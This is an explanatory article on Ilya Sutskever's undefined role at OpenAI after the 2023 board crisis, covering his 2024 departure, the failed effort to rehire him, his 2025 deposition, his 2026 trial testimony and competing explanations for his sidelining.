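After months in an unclear role, Sutskever wrote on X on 14 May 2024 that he had "made the decision to leave OpenAI". He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He said his next project was "very personally meaningful" to him and that he would describe it in due time. Fortune (2024) took this to mean that he was not leaving over safety, and noted that he endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor, Pachocki. His memo accusing Altman of lying was not yet public, nor was a similar memo criticising Brockman, which, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he also sent to the board.

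Altman's message to the staff, which OpenAI (2024) published the same day, was just as warm. He called Sutskever "a dear friend" and, as he had in November, a guiding light. He also wrote that Sutskever had "something personally meaningful" to work on, a phrase Sutskever had used too, which suggests that the two had agreed on what to say. They differed slightly on who had decided. Sutskever said he had, while Altman wrote that "Ilya and OpenAI are going to part ways." Neither said what Sutskever had been doing since November.

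Pachocki became chief scientist immediately. He had worked at OpenAI since 2017 and had led the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Altman praised him for running "many of our most important projects", but did not say that he had been standing in for Sutskever. Moon (2024), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, relayed a New York Times report that Pachocki had taken over the absent Sutskever's responsibilities after the crisis. If that is right, Pachocki did the chief scientist's job without the title for much of the period when Sutskever's role was unclear.

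Sutskever's future at OpenAI stayed open a little longer after the news of his departure, although the Irish Times' *OpenAI chief scientist is leaving the company* (2024) wrote that the news ended "months of speculation" about it.

### The failed attempt to bring him back

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had tried to get Sutskever back after he resigned. With Leike gone too, they feared that many more people would leave and that the company might collapse. According to Benzinga's summary of the story, Murati and Brockman went to Sutskever's home with cards and letters from employees urging him to return. Altman also visited him.

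Sutskever considered the offer. Brockman then phoned him and withdrew it because the company had trouble finding him a suitable position in its new structure, according to Windows Central. It also reported that Altman had told Sutskever he was disappointed not to have found him a role. Benzinga and Windows Central were both summarising the Journal, so they do not corroborate each other.

The difficulty is plausible, because OpenAI had given Pachocki the chief scientist's job on the day Sutskever left and broke up the Superalignment team the same week, so neither of his old positions was open. But OpenAI had made both decisions itself, and executives who badly wanted him back could presumably have created a post. Perhaps they had not thought the offer through, or perhaps somebody inside the company objected. The summaries don't name anyone who objected, or any job that Sutskever asked for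 or turned down.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had last spoken to Brockman "maybe a year and a quarter ago", which would have been around the summer of 2024. The phone call about the offer may have been one of their last conversations.

In June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported in September that it had raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee, which implies a staff of about ten. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that the company would be able to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion and suggested that the company might soon show what it had been building.

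### The deposition of October 2025

Sutskever's lawyers designated his deposition highly confidential at the start, so he had little reason to think he was speaking to the public. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported on the testimony after the court unsealed it.

Much of the questioning concerned the 52-page memo in which Sutskever had made the case for dismissing Altman. He had kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked where each claim in the memo came from, and Sutskever usually named Murati. She had told him that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap. She had also told Sutskever that the payments company Stripe had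 in effect fired Brockman. Sutskever did not check the first claim with Lightcap. He did not check the second with Brockman either, saying, "It didn't occur to me."

He did not take the accusations back. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one episode, he said no, but added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This concession about his method weakens the memo as evidence of what Altman did, but the memo is still good evidence of what Sutskever believed in November 2023.

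When Eddy asked what Altman had lied about in the episode involving Pachocki, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". How the two were to share authority was therefore already contentious before the crisis. When Sutskever stopped coming to work, Pachocki was the obvious person to take over, and any talks about Sutskever's return would have had to reopen that question.

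The deposition also helps explain why Sutskever changed sides. He said that the board discussed a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He joined a call with them and was "very unhappy about it". He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever also said Toner had remarked that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

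Sutskever explained his May 2024 departure only briefly. He said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company", and that the purpose of Safe Superintelligence was to do "a new and different kind of research". He did not say when he had the idea.

### The trial of May 2026

Sutskever testified in Musk v. Altman for about an hour on 11 May 2026. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* describes him as apparently dejected about no longer being part of OpenAI. He told the court that he had felt "a great deal of ownership" of the company and had put his life into it. He gave this as his reason for supporting Altman's return, and did not cite renewed trust in him. He still defended the reasons for the firing, saying that executives who lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal". He again criticized how the directors had handled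 it, adding that they had accepted poor legal advice.

He also said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. That seems to conflict with her March 2024 statement that she had fought the firing. Both could be true if she wanted Altman to change, or to leave eventually, but opposed what the directors did that Friday.

At the trial, Brockman said that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before the crisis. According to WIRED, a lawyer for OpenAI said that they had tried to repair the relationship, but that Sutskever had been estranged from both Brockman and Altman ever since. The company's word "estranged" may be a little strong for the early months, since Altman had mentioned being at a dinner party with Sutskever in early 2024. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had last spoken with Altman ten months to a year earlier, so the two were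 still speaking, at least occasionally, after Sutskever had started a competing company.

Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the trial. Musk wanted $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman, so a win for Musk could have cost Sutskever a lot. In the deposition, Sutskever had said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, though he wasn't sure. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. The judge refused, but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

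Self-interest does not explain why Sutskever repeated under oath that Altman had shown a pattern of lying, since that testimony could only hurt a company he partly owned. His mild account of his own departure deserves more caution because it suited OpenAI very well.

The jury did not have to decide whether to believe him. On 18 May it found for OpenAI after less than two hours because Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict did not address Altman's honesty or how OpenAI treated Sutskever after the crisis. Musk said he would appeal.

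### Books and magazine reporting

Two books published in 2025 and a long magazine investigation cover the same events, but their most widely circulated material concerns the firing rather than the months after it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In her account, the directors came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. In April 2026 the New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

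According to Slashdot's summary of an extract from Karen Hao's book, her sources said that Sutskever had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to reach AGI, or to bear the responsibility for it, with Altman in charge. He thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound safety decisions less likely. Altman's return removed neither worry. If Hao's sources are right, Sutskever was negotiating a job under a chief executive he believed was damaging OpenAI's work.

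### Why his role stayed undefined

People have explained Sutskever's unclear role in three main ways: Altman was getting rid of people who had challenged him, both men wanted Sutskever back but could not find him a role, or Sutskever had already moved on to another idea.

The case that Altman pushed Sutskever out starts with motive. Toner testified that the move to fire Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman also had the means, because he was chief executive again and Sutskever was off the board. He had a replacement in Pachocki, who had resigned in protest when the board fired Altman. An executive who wanted to sideline a famous scientist without a scandal might do much the same as Altman did: leave him his title, let someone else do the work, speak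 kindly of him and wait. It also fits that OpenAI withdrew its offer just as Sutskever was considering it. Sutskever's memo had a section accusing Altman of subtle retaliation against Murati.

But Altman did not get rid of everyone who had acted against him. D'Angelo voted to fire him and stayed on the board. Murati supplied most of the memo's screenshots and remained chief technology officer until she chose to leave in September 2024, although the press had reported in March that she had complained about Altman. Altman may not have known how large her part was. His visit to Sutskever's home is also hard to reconcile with wanting Sutskever gone, unless its purpose was to calm the staff.

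Sutskever's own answer also counts against this explanation. When Musk's lawyer asked him why he left OpenAI, he talked about his new vision and didn't say that Altman had forced him out, which the lawyer would have welcomed. His stake gave him a reason to be tactful, but he had called Altman a liar despite it.

Altman's statements, from his November message to his answers in March, suggest that both sides wanted Sutskever to return but could not find a role for him. The Journal reported that three executives went to see Sutskever and that he took the offer seriously, which supports Altman's account. There was also a real obstacle, since Altman would have had to take authority over research from Pachocki to give it back to Sutskever.

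The best evidence for this explanation dates from after 14 May, which weakens it. Until then Sutskever was still chief scientist and co-lead of the Superalignment team, so he already had two roles that suited him on paper. People familiar with the team said he lacked access to its work. "No role could be found" can explain his unclear position only if it means that OpenAI's leaders were unwilling to let him do the jobs he already had, or that he was unwilling to do them under Altman. Either is plausible after what had happened, and both are matters of trust.

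Sutskever's own statements, in public in 2024 and under oath in 2025, support the explanation that he had already moved on. Altman also wrote at the time that Sutskever had something else to work on. Sutskever's announcement of a company within weeks of leaving supports it too, as does the fact that he was still running it in 2026. If he had been thinking about a different kind of research since the winter, he had little reason to press for a settlement at OpenAI, and Altman had nothing definite to announce. That would also explain why Altman told Fridman in March that Sutskever's plans were a question for Sutskever.

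However, there is no evidence that Sutskever had the idea for a new research programme that winter. He stopped coming to the office straight after the crisis, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if he had thought of the programme that same week. He began his answer with "ultimately", which suggests that the vision decided the matter in the end, but that he may have had other reasons before then. He was also willing to consider going back after he had announced his exit, so in late May he was apparently not yet sure that the work needed a new company.

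Sutskever's role most likely became unclear because he and OpenAI's leaders no longer trusted each other, and stayed unclear because Pachocki was doing the work and nobody was forced to decide. The new idea then gave Sutskever a reason to leave. Altman may instead have deliberately tried to keep him out, and a record of their discussions between December and May could still show this.
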